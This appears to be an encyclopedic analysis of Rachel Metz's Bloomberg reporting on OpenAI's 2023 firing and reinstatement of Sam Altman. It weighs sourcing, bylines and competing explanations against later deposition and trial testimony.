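# Rachel Metz's Bloomberg reporting on OpenAI, from the 2023 board crisis to the 2024 safety departures

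## Rachel Metz, Bloomberg's OpenAI coverage and who wrote what

Rachel Metz has covered artificial intelligence for Bloomberg News since early 2023, including OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Altman got his job back after five days of bargaining. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together ran the company's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned, and OpenAI broke up their team.

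Bloomberg covered OpenAI as a team. More than a dozen of its journalists are credited on stories from the first few days of the board crisis alone, some as authors and others as contributors in a note at the end. Metz wrote some stories by herself, shared the byline on others, and only helped with one of the best known, so judging her reporting requires first checking what she did on each story.

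When Bloomberg hired Metz, the business journalism website Talking Biz News reported that she had covered technology for the Associated Press from March 2007 to January 2012, then worked as senior editor for mobile at MIT Technology Review, and then as a senior writer at CNN Business on AI and on virtual and augmented reality. A speaker biography from RAISE Summit, an AI conference, says she joined Bloomberg in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She has continued to cover AI. Fortune, which republishes Bloomberg stories, lists her byline on pieces as recent as August 2026, and Insurance Journal has run her reports, some with co-authors, on lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths.

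Readers easily confuse Rachel Metz with Cade Metz, who covered the same events for The New York Times. Both appear in the blog post *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a running collection of press extracts. It lists Rachel as one of four authors of a Bloomberg story on the negotiations and Cade as one of three authors of a Times story about a director's research paper. Bibliographies that give only surnames add to the confusion. "Metz & Mickle 2023" is Cade, writing with Tripp Mickle in the Times, while "Chafkin & Metz 2023" is Rachel, writing with Max Chafkin at Bloomberg. At least one citation of the four-author story mistakenly lists her as "Richard Metz".

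### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit still controlled its commercial subsidiary, which sold ChatGPT and could take investors' money if their returns were capped. The nonprofit's board therefore governed a business that was in talks to sell employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit, but no matching duty to make money for investors. They were unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023).

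On the morning of 17 November the board had six members, whom Bloomberg (2023) listed four days later. Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

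The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority could also dismiss the chief executive. The board had six members, so a majority was four. If Altman and Brockman were opposed, all three outside directors and Sutskever had to agree. Four votes would not have been enough a few months earlier, when the board had nine members and a majority was five. The investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd all left the board during 2023.

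Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote. It had committed about $13 billion, part of it as credits for its own computing services, in return for a share of future profits. In December 2023 it insisted that it did not own a stake in OpenAI. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers, so Microsoft had much more influence than its formal position suggested.

In July 2023 Sutskever and Leike, a fellow OpenAI researcher, formed the Superalignment team to find ways of keeping human control over AI systems that are smarter than people. Sutskever was therefore joint head of the team when the outsiders needed his vote as a director that November. OpenAI dissolved the team the following May.

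### Bylines, contributor credits and anonymous sources

Bloomberg lists a story's authors in the byline at the top. There is often also a contributor credit at the foot, beginning "With assistance from", for reporters who helped but are not authors. *Silicon Valley Boardroom Coup Leads to Ouster of an AI Champion*, Bloomberg's first long account of the firing, published on the night of 17 November, has both. Hannah Miller, Brad Stone, Shirin Ghaffary and Ashlee Vance are in the byline. Metz is second of five in the contributor credit, after Emily Chang and before Priya Anand, Jackie Davalos and Sarah McBride.

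A contributor credit reads the same whether the person found the main source or checked a job title, so no single statement in the coup story can safely be credited to Metz or blamed on her. Shared bylines pose a milder version of this problem. All the authors are responsible for the whole text, but nobody outside the newsroom knows who spoke to whom.

Much of what Bloomberg learned about the crisis came from anonymous sources, whose names the reporter knows but does not publish. Its reporters usually say how many such sources there were, how they knew and why they withheld their names. In the coup story, which BNN Bloomberg, a Canadian business channel, republished in full as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023), the central account comes from "a person with direct knowledge of the matter", who did not want to be identified "discussing private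 information". Two days later, the story on the deadlocked negotiations cited "people familiar with the negotiations", who asked for anonymity because the talks were private. By 8 December, Bloomberg was citing "multiple people familiar with the board’s thinking".

An account attributed to one person, however well placed, gives the reader no sign that anybody else confirmed it. "Direct knowledge" suggests someone who was in the conversation or saw the documents, while "familiar with" could include an adviser whom a director had briefed. The phrases seldom reveal which side the source was on. Someone familiar with the board's thinking might be a director or a director's lawyer, and with reputations at stake, either would have had an interest in how the story was told. When the reason given for anonymity is that a conversation was private, the reader still doesn't know why the source talked.

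Even counting the sources can be difficult. The coup story cites one person with direct knowledge of the dispute and a person "with knowledge of the investment proposal", a chip venture for which Altman was seeking money. It then attributes a statement about directors' unease with only "the person said". Grammatically, this refers to the person who knew about the chip venture, who may or may not also be the person who knew about the dispute.

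Some passages have no attribution. The coup story and the 8 December story both describe Sutskever's standing at the company in a few almost identical sentences, and neither gives a source for them. The December sentences look like reused copy and add no evidence, though a reader could mistake them for fresh confirmation of the November report.

Elsewhere the reporters were more open about where their material came from. The 8 December story credited The Washington Post, The New Yorker and The New York Times with details those publications had printed first. Bloomberg Law's *The Coups and Concessions That Brought Altman Back to OpenAI* (2023), a long narrative from 22 November, opens by quoting an internal Slack message and makes clear that Bloomberg had seen it. A message that reporters have read is better evidence of what an executive wrote than someone's memory of it, but no better evidence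 that what she wrote was true.

### The stories and their surviving copies

Bloomberg's originals are behind a paywall, so most non-subscribers know them through copies syndicated to other outlets, or through the opening lines that Bloomberg Law, a sister service for lawyers, shows for free. The copies keep different parts of the credits. BNN Bloomberg printed both the coup story and the 8 December story with their contributor credits, but replaced the authors' names with "Bloomberg News". Fortune names the authors, adds "Bloomberg" after them, and often writes its own headline. *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), the copy in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, omits both authors and contributors and uses British spelling, but the wording is otherwise the same.

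Other changes affect the meaning. The deadlock story has the same opening in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Negotiations to Reinstate Altman Snag Over Board Role* (2023) and in Time, and both versions say that "resolution could come quickly". Fortune's copy (2023) instead has "The decision to restore Altman's role as CEO could come quickly", which comes close to assuming the outcome that the other version leaves open. Fortune's editors may have rewritten the line or taken it from an earlier Bloomberg text. Bloomberg revises its stories after publication and puts the number of revisions in brackets after the headline. The Bloomberg Law text is marked "(1)", and a version of the story was online nearly two hours before it.

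The article by Chafkin and Metz changed even faster. An early version was online by the evening of 19 November, American time. When Bloomberg Law's *The Doomed Mission Behind Sam Altman’s Shock Ouster From OpenAI* (2023) appeared about twenty hours later, the count had reached "(3)". In between, OpenAI appointed a new interim chief executive and Microsoft offered Altman a job, so two people quoting "the Bloomberg story" from that day may be quoting different texts.

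Headlines also change. BNN Bloomberg's headline for the coup story, which mentions "debates" between Altman and the board, matches the web address of Bloomberg's original, so Bloomberg itself probably used the milder headline first, or alongside the one about a coup. The text may have been the same under both, but the two headlines give readers different expectations of the story.

The evidence for Metz's authorship varies by story. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ousts Altman as CEO; Board Says It Lost Confidence in Him* (2023), which covers the breaking news of 17 November, has no byline. Later citations of the original name Metz as sole author, and nothing contradicts them, but they are second-hand. The evidence is stronger for the deadlock story, because the blog post that quotes it names all four authors. Metz (2023) reported Altman's formal reinstatement on 29 November under her name alone,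 and the story on Sutskever's departure also names only her.

Copies of the same article can have dates a day or more apart. Bloomberg Law uses Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead of San Francisco in winter, so its copy of *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) is dated 9 December, while BNN Bloomberg's is dated 8 December. The Star ran the article on 11 December. The dates below are American.

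| Date | Headline or subject | Metz's role | Where to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov 2023 | *OpenAI Ousts Altman as CEO; Board Says It Lost Confidence in Him* | Sole author, according to later citations | Opening at Bloomberg Law |
| 17 Nov 2023 | *Silicon Valley Boardroom Coup Leads to Ouster of an AI Champion* | Contributor | Full Bloomberg text at BNN Bloomberg, under another headline |
| 19 Nov 2023 | *OpenAI Negotiations to Reinstate Altman Hit Snag Over Board Role* | Co-author with Emily Chang, Edward Ludlow and Dina Bass | Time and Fortune; opening at Bloomberg Law |
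| 19 Nov 2023 | *The Doomed Mission Behind Sam Altman’s Shock Ouster From OpenAI* | Co-author with Max Chafkin | Opening of a later version at Bloomberg Law |
| 22 Nov 2023 | *The Coups and Concessions That Brought Altman Back to OpenAI* | Not established | Opening at Bloomberg Law |
| 29 Nov 2023 | Altman's formal reinstatement | Sole author | Metz in Fortune's copy |
| 8 Dec 2023 | *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* | Not established | Full Bloomberg text at BNN Bloomberg; also The Star |
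| 14 May 2024 | Sutskever's exit; Fortune's headline begins *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster* | Sole author | Fortune |
| 17 May 2024 | The end of the Superalignment team | Not established | Bloomberg, for subscribers |

The 17 May story is missing from Fortune's list of Metz's work, but that proves little because the list holds only what Fortune chose to republish. The 8 December story is a more serious gap because it is one of Bloomberg's most detailed accounts of what the directors were thinking. Its contributor credit names Ghaffary and McBride, not Metz, but she may have been an author. Later citations credit her with a different story from the same day, on the law firm that OpenAI had picked to investigate the firing. She could plausibly have worked on both, but that is a guess and not enough to credit her with the story about the directors.

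## Why Altman was fired, in Bloomberg's first account and in others

The only reason OpenAI's board gave for dismissing Altman was his lack of candour with directors, and it gave no example. Metz's breaking-news story of 17 November 2023 gave no other reason, at least in its headline. By the end of the night, Bloomberg's "boardroom coup" story, to which Metz contributed, reported that OpenAI had removed Altman after "a series of escalating disagreements" about how to keep AI safe while making money from it. The reporters gave no source for this claim, which opens the story, so its support has to come from five more specific claims further down. Bloomberg repeated those five claims in later stories, but did not always attribute them to the same sources.

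| Claim on 17 November | Source given that night | Source given later |
|---|---|---|
| Altman clashed with directors, especially Sutskever, over the speed of development, commercialisation and harm to the public | One person with direct knowledge | "People with knowledge of the matter" (22 November) |
| Altman was seeking tens of billions of dollars for an AI chip company | One person with knowledge of the proposal | "People familiar with the matter" (19 November), then one person again (22 November) |
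| Sutskever and his allies disliked Altman raising money on OpenAI's name, and doubted that the new businesses would share its governance | "The person" | A vaguer version with no source (22 November) |
| Altman and Brockman's friction with Sutskever led to a smaller role for him in October | None | One source familiar with the relationship, in a story by Chafkin and Metz (19 November); none (8 December) |
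| Sutskever appealed to the board and won over some members, including Toner | None | None (8 December) |

The claim about speed, commerce and harm matters most, because the opening sentence depends on it. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman to return as CEO at OpenAI* (2023), published on 22 November, uses almost the same wording as five days earlier, but changes "a person" to "people". This suggests that at least two people had by then told Bloomberg something of the kind. It doesn't show whether the second person knew it independently or had heard it from the first, or whether both thought the clashes had caused the firing. Someone could confirm that Altman and Sutskever argued about speed without knowing why four directors voted as they did.

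It is also possible that nobody new had come forward. On 19 November two Bloomberg reporters, Edward Ludlow and Ashlee Vance, had reported differences over safety and speed, citing one person familiar with the matter. The plural "people" could come from counting that person and the 17 November source separately, even if they were the same person.

The sourcing for the chip venture is a reason not to read too much into these phrases. Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East for a new chip venture* (2023) shows that Ludlow and Vance credited the fundraising to several people and added that the project was code-named Tigris. Three days later Bloomberg again cited "a person with knowledge of the investment proposal", the phrase from the first night, probably because it had reused the old paragraph.

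Repetition also made the explanation seem more certain. Bloomberg's *Altman to return as OpenAI CEO with Taylor, Summers on new board*, another version of the 22 November story, states the dispute over speed and money as fact near the top. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023), published the day after the firing, acknowledged that the full story was unknown but traced the conflict to Altman's rush to commercialise AI. Because it cited Bloomberg for how the board had split, people who read both outlets that weekend had not necessarily seen two independent accounts.

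### Safety against commerce, and Lightcap's denial

The background Bloomberg included made the firing look like the latest episode in a long dispute over safety and profit. In its coup story, Bloomberg wrote that the same dispute was why Elon Musk broke with OpenAI in 2018 and why a group of employees left in 2020 to found Anthropic, a rival AI company. It gave no source for either explanation. It also wrote that Sutskever's "concerns" had been building, and then that he had formed a team in July to control superintelligent AI, so readers would naturally conclude that his concerns were about dangerous AI.

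The explanation for Musk's exit now looks too simple, because he and Altman both testified in 2026 about a 2017 struggle for control of the company. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk thought his funding should earn him a matching share of the planned for-profit business, and Altman objected to Musk's demand for complete control of it.

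In their story of 19 November, Chafkin and Metz went furthest in presenting the firing as a conflict between safety and commerce. In the copy published by Time, they wrote that the board was "ultimately controlled by the interests of scientists" who feared that OpenAI's expansion was out of control. They linked some directors to effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers towards doing the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophic AI. "On Friday though, the skeptics won out," they concluded. But the article's list of directors shows that only one of the four who voted to fire Altman, Sutskever, was an AI scientist.

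Chafkin and Metz also described a trigger for the firing. At OpenAI's first developer conference, on 6 November, Altman announced customised versions of ChatGPT that might one day act on their own. A single source told them that these and other announcements infuriated Sutskever. In the days that followed, they wrote, he took his concerns to the board.

The same article contains the best evidence then available against its main argument. On 18 November Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent staff a memo about the firing. According to Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI’s CEO*, he wrote that the decision was "not made in response to malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Chafkin and Metz reported this and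 said explicitly that Lightcap was ruling out a debate over safety, but a few paragraphs later they again treated the firing as "a philosophical disagreement".

They had some reason for caution about the memo. Lightcap was not a director, the firing had surprised him, and OpenAI's executives were already trying to bring Altman back. His denial was also narrower than it sounds, since a dispute over how fast to release products need not involve a failure of safety practices. Even so, it deserved more than a passing mention, because he was a named executive making a specific statement in writing, while the case for a philosophical clash came largely from people Bloomberg could not name.

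### Rival explanations

*Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* reproduces extracts from most of the other newsrooms' accounts. On 17 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the firing followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. It cited people with knowledge of the situation and had a transcript of that afternoon's staff meeting, where Sutskever told employees that the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which was to build AI that benefits everyone. His statement is the strongest early evidence for a safety motive because he was a director and his words were recorded. But a director could think that the mission required an honest chief executive without wanting one who would develop AI more slowly.

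The Atlantic described factions that had formed years earlier, and quoted a 2019 staff email in which Altman called them "tribes". These factions help explain why people distrusted one another, but not why the board acted in November 2023. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps* drew on The Atlantic's account but still called the cause of the firing unclear.

On 22 November Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity, and that the letter was a key development before Altman's firing. The work was on a project called Q*, which reportedly could solve school-level mathematics problems. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. The blogger Nick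 Heer noticed at the time that two sources against one settles little. Neither the reasons that Toner later gave in interviews nor those that former directors gave at trial, as the press reported them, included Q*. The letter may have existed, but the evidence that it led to Altman's firing is weak.

Two less dramatic reports have held up better. Within days of the firing, the journalist Eric Newcomer wrote that, according to his sources, some directors found Altman dishonest and felt unable to oversee the company because they could not believe him. Kali Hays reported that Sutskever had offered employees two explanations: Altman had given two people the same project, and he had told two directors different things about an employee. Employees reportedly found these explanations baffling, and the incidents do sound too minor to justify firing a chief executive, unless the directors saw them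 as examples of a habit.

In November, The Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the incident, that Altman's mentor Paul Graham had removed him from the start-up investor Y Combinator in 2019 over worries that he put his own interests first. In December, it reported that senior OpenAI employees had complained to the board about psychologically abusive behaviour by Altman. In an interview published by The Wall Street Journal that month, Toner said the board had wanted to fire Altman because of a lack of trust, not safety concerns.

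Bloomberg's own account had changed by then. On 8 December, it reported that directors had worried for months about Altman's "strategic maneuvering" and lack of openness, according to several people familiar with their thinking. Bloomberg no longer mentioned the quarrel over commercialisation, and it did not tell readers that its explanation had changed since November.

The new account centred on a research paper Toner had co-written, which contained some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Altman worried about how it would look to regulators, since the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company. According to Bloomberg's sources, he then lobbied directors one by one to remove Toner and misrepresented what the others thought. He allegedly told some of them that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", a description McCauley resisted. He later offered to apologise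 publicly for misrepresenting directors' views. One person said the board hesitated because an apology for one incident might make that incident look like the only reason for the firing.

### Sutskever's memo and the sworn evidence

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies, and that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions".

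Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal gave details of the safety allegations in a 2025 excerpt from her book on OpenAI. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board.

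Hagey also reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had voiced doubts about Altman and helped to document his conduct. Sutskever confirmed much of her role under oath on 1 October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati.

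Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wanted the board to fire Altman and had been considering it for at least a year. He testified that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left, because too much of the board had been friendly with Altman.

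The deposition also showed how little anyone had checked the memo's claims. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever where each allegation came from. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, who later wrote to staff that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to the head of personnel or to others who could have confirmed or denied parts of the memo. He said it "didn't occur" to him. He had suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but didn't know whether they had. He now thought the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced.

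None of this shows that the allegations were false. Sutskever said he had learned no facts that changed his view. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little obvious reason to make its chief executive look worse. But the 52-page memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because it relied so heavily on one colleague's word.

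The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation added Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, to Altman's accusers. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described memos by Amodei and Sutskever as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei runs a competitor and so has his own interest in the matter. But his complaints date from before Murati and Sutskever began collecting theirs, which makes it harder to attribute the whole case to a falling-out in 2023.

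At the trial in May 2026, Toner gave much the same explanation as she had in 2023. She testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). A longer extract in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* adds that two members of his inner management team had raised concerns with the board. The Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which other people were copying Altman's dishonesty. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, likewise reported that lies and deception were central to a former director's reasons for voting to remove him.

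Toner and McCauley were defending a decision for which they had taken heavy criticism. Murati was in a different position. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, and that he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a better justification. She leads a rival company now, but she had no vote in 2023 to justify. She was also speaking from her own experience, which goes some way to repairing the second-hand evidence in Sutskever's memo. (Bloomberg reported that she had accused Musk of "creating chaos". This was probably a slip, because in Khaleej Times' account the phrase is about Altman, like the rest of her complaint.)

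### Altman's answer

Altman has consistently denied the charge of dishonesty. According to The Decoder, he conceded in late 2023 that his handling of the directors over Toner had been "ham-fisted", but denied manipulating them. He regarded the conversations as a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate", and thought that some directors were inexperienced and intimidated by their responsibilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg for its 8 December story that the directors' account differed significantly from Altman's memory, and that the senior leadership team had unanimously asked for him back. Altman said that he had not benefited from the Startup Fund.

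Sutskever's deposition partly supports Altman in the dispute over Toner. Bloomberg's sources said that Altman had wrongly suggested that other directors wanted her removed. Sutskever testified that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had supported it at one point. He considered her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate". The charge of misrepresentation therefore depends on what Altman said about the other directors, above all McCauley.

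In court, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," he replied. Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused him of lying to or misleading people. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Musk's side had an obvious interest in attacking his character, but Altman's general denials leave the specific allegations, such as the one about the GPT-4 approvals, largely unanswered.

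### How the first account held up

Bloomberg's claim on the first night that Sutskever's role had been reduced, for which it gave no source, has held up well. An account in the Deccan Herald cited two people who said he objected to his diminished position. In his memo, he complained that Altman had undermined him and set another researcher, Jakub, against him. Sutskever testified that Altman had told the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run, and that he regarded this as lying. His grievance, which looked like hurt pride in November, was therefore part of the case about Altman's honesty.

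Bloomberg was only partly right that Sutskever "appealed to the board". He did tell the outside directors what he thought of Altman, but they then asked him for evidence. He believed the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. The coup story did not mention D'Angelo's part in the firing. The trigger that Chafkin and Metz reported, a conference on 6 November, also looks doubtful. If Sutskever had wanted Altman out for a year, and directors were discussing it earlier in the autumn, the conference can at most have added to his anger.

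The chip fundraising was real, but there is little evidence that it decided any director's vote. As with the later complaint about the Startup Fund, directors worried about a business that Altman ran outside their control. Wired reported another case in December 2023, in which OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI, a start-up in which Altman had personally invested. Bloomberg had identified a real concern, though perhaps not the most important example of it.

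The most serious omission was Murati's role. The coup story describes her only as the engineer the board had chosen to replace Altman temporarily, and doesn't mention that she had supplied much of the evidence against him. Even on 8 December, Bloomberg referred only to "some senior executives" who were afraid of Altman finding out. It would be harsh to blame the reporters for missing, within hours, a secret email that only three directors had received. It is fairer to fault them for quoting the board's public statement that Altman was not candid with it and then explaining the firing by something else.

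Safety is still part of the explanation, because several of the alleged deceptions were about safety procedures. That seems to conflict with both Lightcap's blanket denial and Toner's statement that safety was not the reason. Their statements can be reconciled with the allegations if the directors had no fixed objection to Altman's pace but believed that he was misinforming them about the checks. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". On this reading, honesty mattered so much because directors who could not trust Altman's reports could not judge whether a product was safe to release.

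This account differs from the story of sceptical scientists defeating a businessman, and some of its details are uncertain. One section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model announced at the November conference, needed review by the joint safety board. When Eddy asked whether the model had gone through that review, Sutskever didn't know. He said he had believed at the time that he knew Altman's position on it, but only "through secondhand knowledge".

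## The fight over Altman's return and who should govern OpenAI

By Sunday 19 November 2023, two days after the firing, a group of OpenAI's executives and investors was negotiating with the directors to bring Altman back. That afternoon, Metz and three colleagues reported that the talks had stalled over who should sit on the board and what it should do (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023, *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*). Less than eight hours after Fortune published its copy of the article, news broke that the board had picked somebody else as chief executive.

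### The story of 19 November

The boldest claim in the story was that the directors had "agreed in principle to step down" but were refusing to do so officially. The reporters gave no source for it, though they attributed the previous sentence to people familiar with the negotiations. The Verge's *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023) had made almost the same claim the night before, citing "a source close to Altman", who added that the board had since "waffled" and let a 5pm deadline pass. Bloomberg may have confirmed the claim with someone on the other side, but readers couldn't tell from the story.

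Evidence from the 2026 trial suggests that the directors did make some kind of offer. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field describes texts that Altman and Murati, then interim chief executive, exchanged that Sunday evening. Altman asked her why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration". He had little reason to invent this, since Murati was an ally and was talking to the directors herself.

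But the board never accepted his terms, according to Financial News' *Sam Altman not returning as CEO of OpenAI* (2023). The phrase "agreed in principle" probably came from people who wanted the directors gone and were optimistically describing a conditional willingness to leave. Even Microsoft grew wary of such reports. When Murati texted its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, on Monday morning that they were "close to having the board resign", he replied, "For real this time?"

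The reporters were more accurate about the new board. Several people told them that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would be on it, and he became its chairman. But a later Bloomberg report said only that Taylor "could" become a director, according to APH Networks' *OpenAI’s board may be coming around to Sam Altman returning*. He was also an easier choice than most, because the old board had talked to him about a seat before the firing, as Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported. Bloomberg was rightly cautious about whether Microsoft would take a seat, since Microsoft got only a non-voting observer.

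The suggestion that a decision to restore Altman "could come quickly" was the least accurate. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that the board chose Shear late that night. Employees "streamed out" of the headquarters after hearing the news, according to The Information, whose account GDN Online carried. Two days later, Altman did reach a deal to return, and the Bloomberg reporters had warned that the talks were "fluid". But their story did not prepare readers for the possibility that the directors would appoint an outsider and carry on.

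### Whose account Bloomberg carried

Most of the story's "people familiar with the negotiations" seem to have been on Altman's side. It names Murati, Lightcap and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as pushing for the board to resign, and puts Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the centre of the talks. It cites people "familiar with his thinking" on what Altman wants, but for the directors' views it only quotes their public statement from two days earlier. One detail, that the directors were vetting possible successors, might have come from their side. Fortune's copy of the story doesn't mention any attempt to reach them.

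Other newsrooms relied on similar sources. The Information's *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go* attributed the claim in its headline to a person familiar with the discussions. It was more specific than Bloomberg about the investors' campaign, reporting that the venture firm Sequoia Capital was encouraging Microsoft executives to help arrange Altman's return. The Verge also cited multiple people familiar with the talks, but it identified one as close to Altman, so readers could take that connection into account.

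The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* was the most balanced of the four. Its reporters said they could not reach the directors, but on Sunday "a person familiar with the board" told them that a mounting loss of trust, not any single incident, had led to the firing. So it was possible to get the board's side that weekend, but it was not very informative because the person declined to give any examples.

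The directors bear much of the blame for this. On Sunday they issued a statement that defended their decision and accused Altman of a "lack of transparency" that undermined their supervision of the company, but they again gave no example. Shear (2023) posted the next morning that he had checked their reasoning before taking the job and that it did not involve "any specific disagreement on safety", but he didn't say what it did involve. Platformer concluded that "in the end their silence doomed them". Bloomberg could not quote an explanation because nobody would give one, but its reporters could have told readers that most of the people describing the talks wanted Altman back.

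The imbalance made the story seem to be about when the board would leave. If it had already agreed to go, its reasons for firing Altman hardly mattered. Three days later, Bloomberg's long reconstruction, in Bloomberg Law's copy, still opened with the executives gathered at Altman's home for "another day of fighting with the company's board".

### Murati, the texts and the staff letter

Bloomberg had only one source for its list of executives who wanted the board to resign, but it was right about Murati. According to Capital Brief's *Altman will not return to OpenAI, Emmett Shear to be interim CEO*, Bloomberg also reported that weekend that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. In the texts, Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said yes. The reporters did not know that she had also given the board much of its evidence against Altman.

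Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts in 14 hours. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she answered, "Sam this is very bad." She wrote that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive and wanted a replacement that night, whom she described as "rando twitch guy". Altman said he was willing to "just walk away if that helps". The directors had told the public very little, but they were explaining themselves in detail to Murati, who was reporting back to Altman.

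The texts also show that Murati doubted the staff revolt would sway the board. On 22 November Bloomberg reported that within hours of Shear's appointment, most of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might quit and join Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman returned. More than 750 eventually signed, and Murati was the first signatory. When Altman asked her whether it was time to send the letter to the board, she thought it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks).

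Altman knew about the letter and discussed its timing with the interim chief executive, which makes the letter look less like a purely spontaneous protest. This doesn't mean that he wrote it or that the employees' anger was insincere. Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was expected to lead the planned purchase of their shares, and Bloomberg reported that the firm had told OpenAI Altman's departure would affect its plans.

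Sutskever signed too, and posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. At the trial he gave a narrower reason, that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He could have acted for that reason and still believed everything he had told the directors about Altman.

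Toner was harshest about Murati. She testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the firing and "totally uninterested" in telling her staff how much her conversations with the board had contributed to it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati's deposition does not suggest that she had changed her mind about Altman. According to a Verge report that TechYes republished, she testified that Altman and Kwon had told her different things about a model's safety review, and that she put the model through the review to be safe.

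Murati answered Toner in June 2026, in an interview with Emily Chang, one of Metz's co-authors on the 19 November story. In the transcript, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), she stands by the feedback she gave the board. She says she changed course when she realised the board's decision was "potentially catastrophic" for the company. She also says OpenAI would "quite likely" have "imploded" if she had not acted, and that in hindsight she would have asked more about the transition plan, because there wasn't one.

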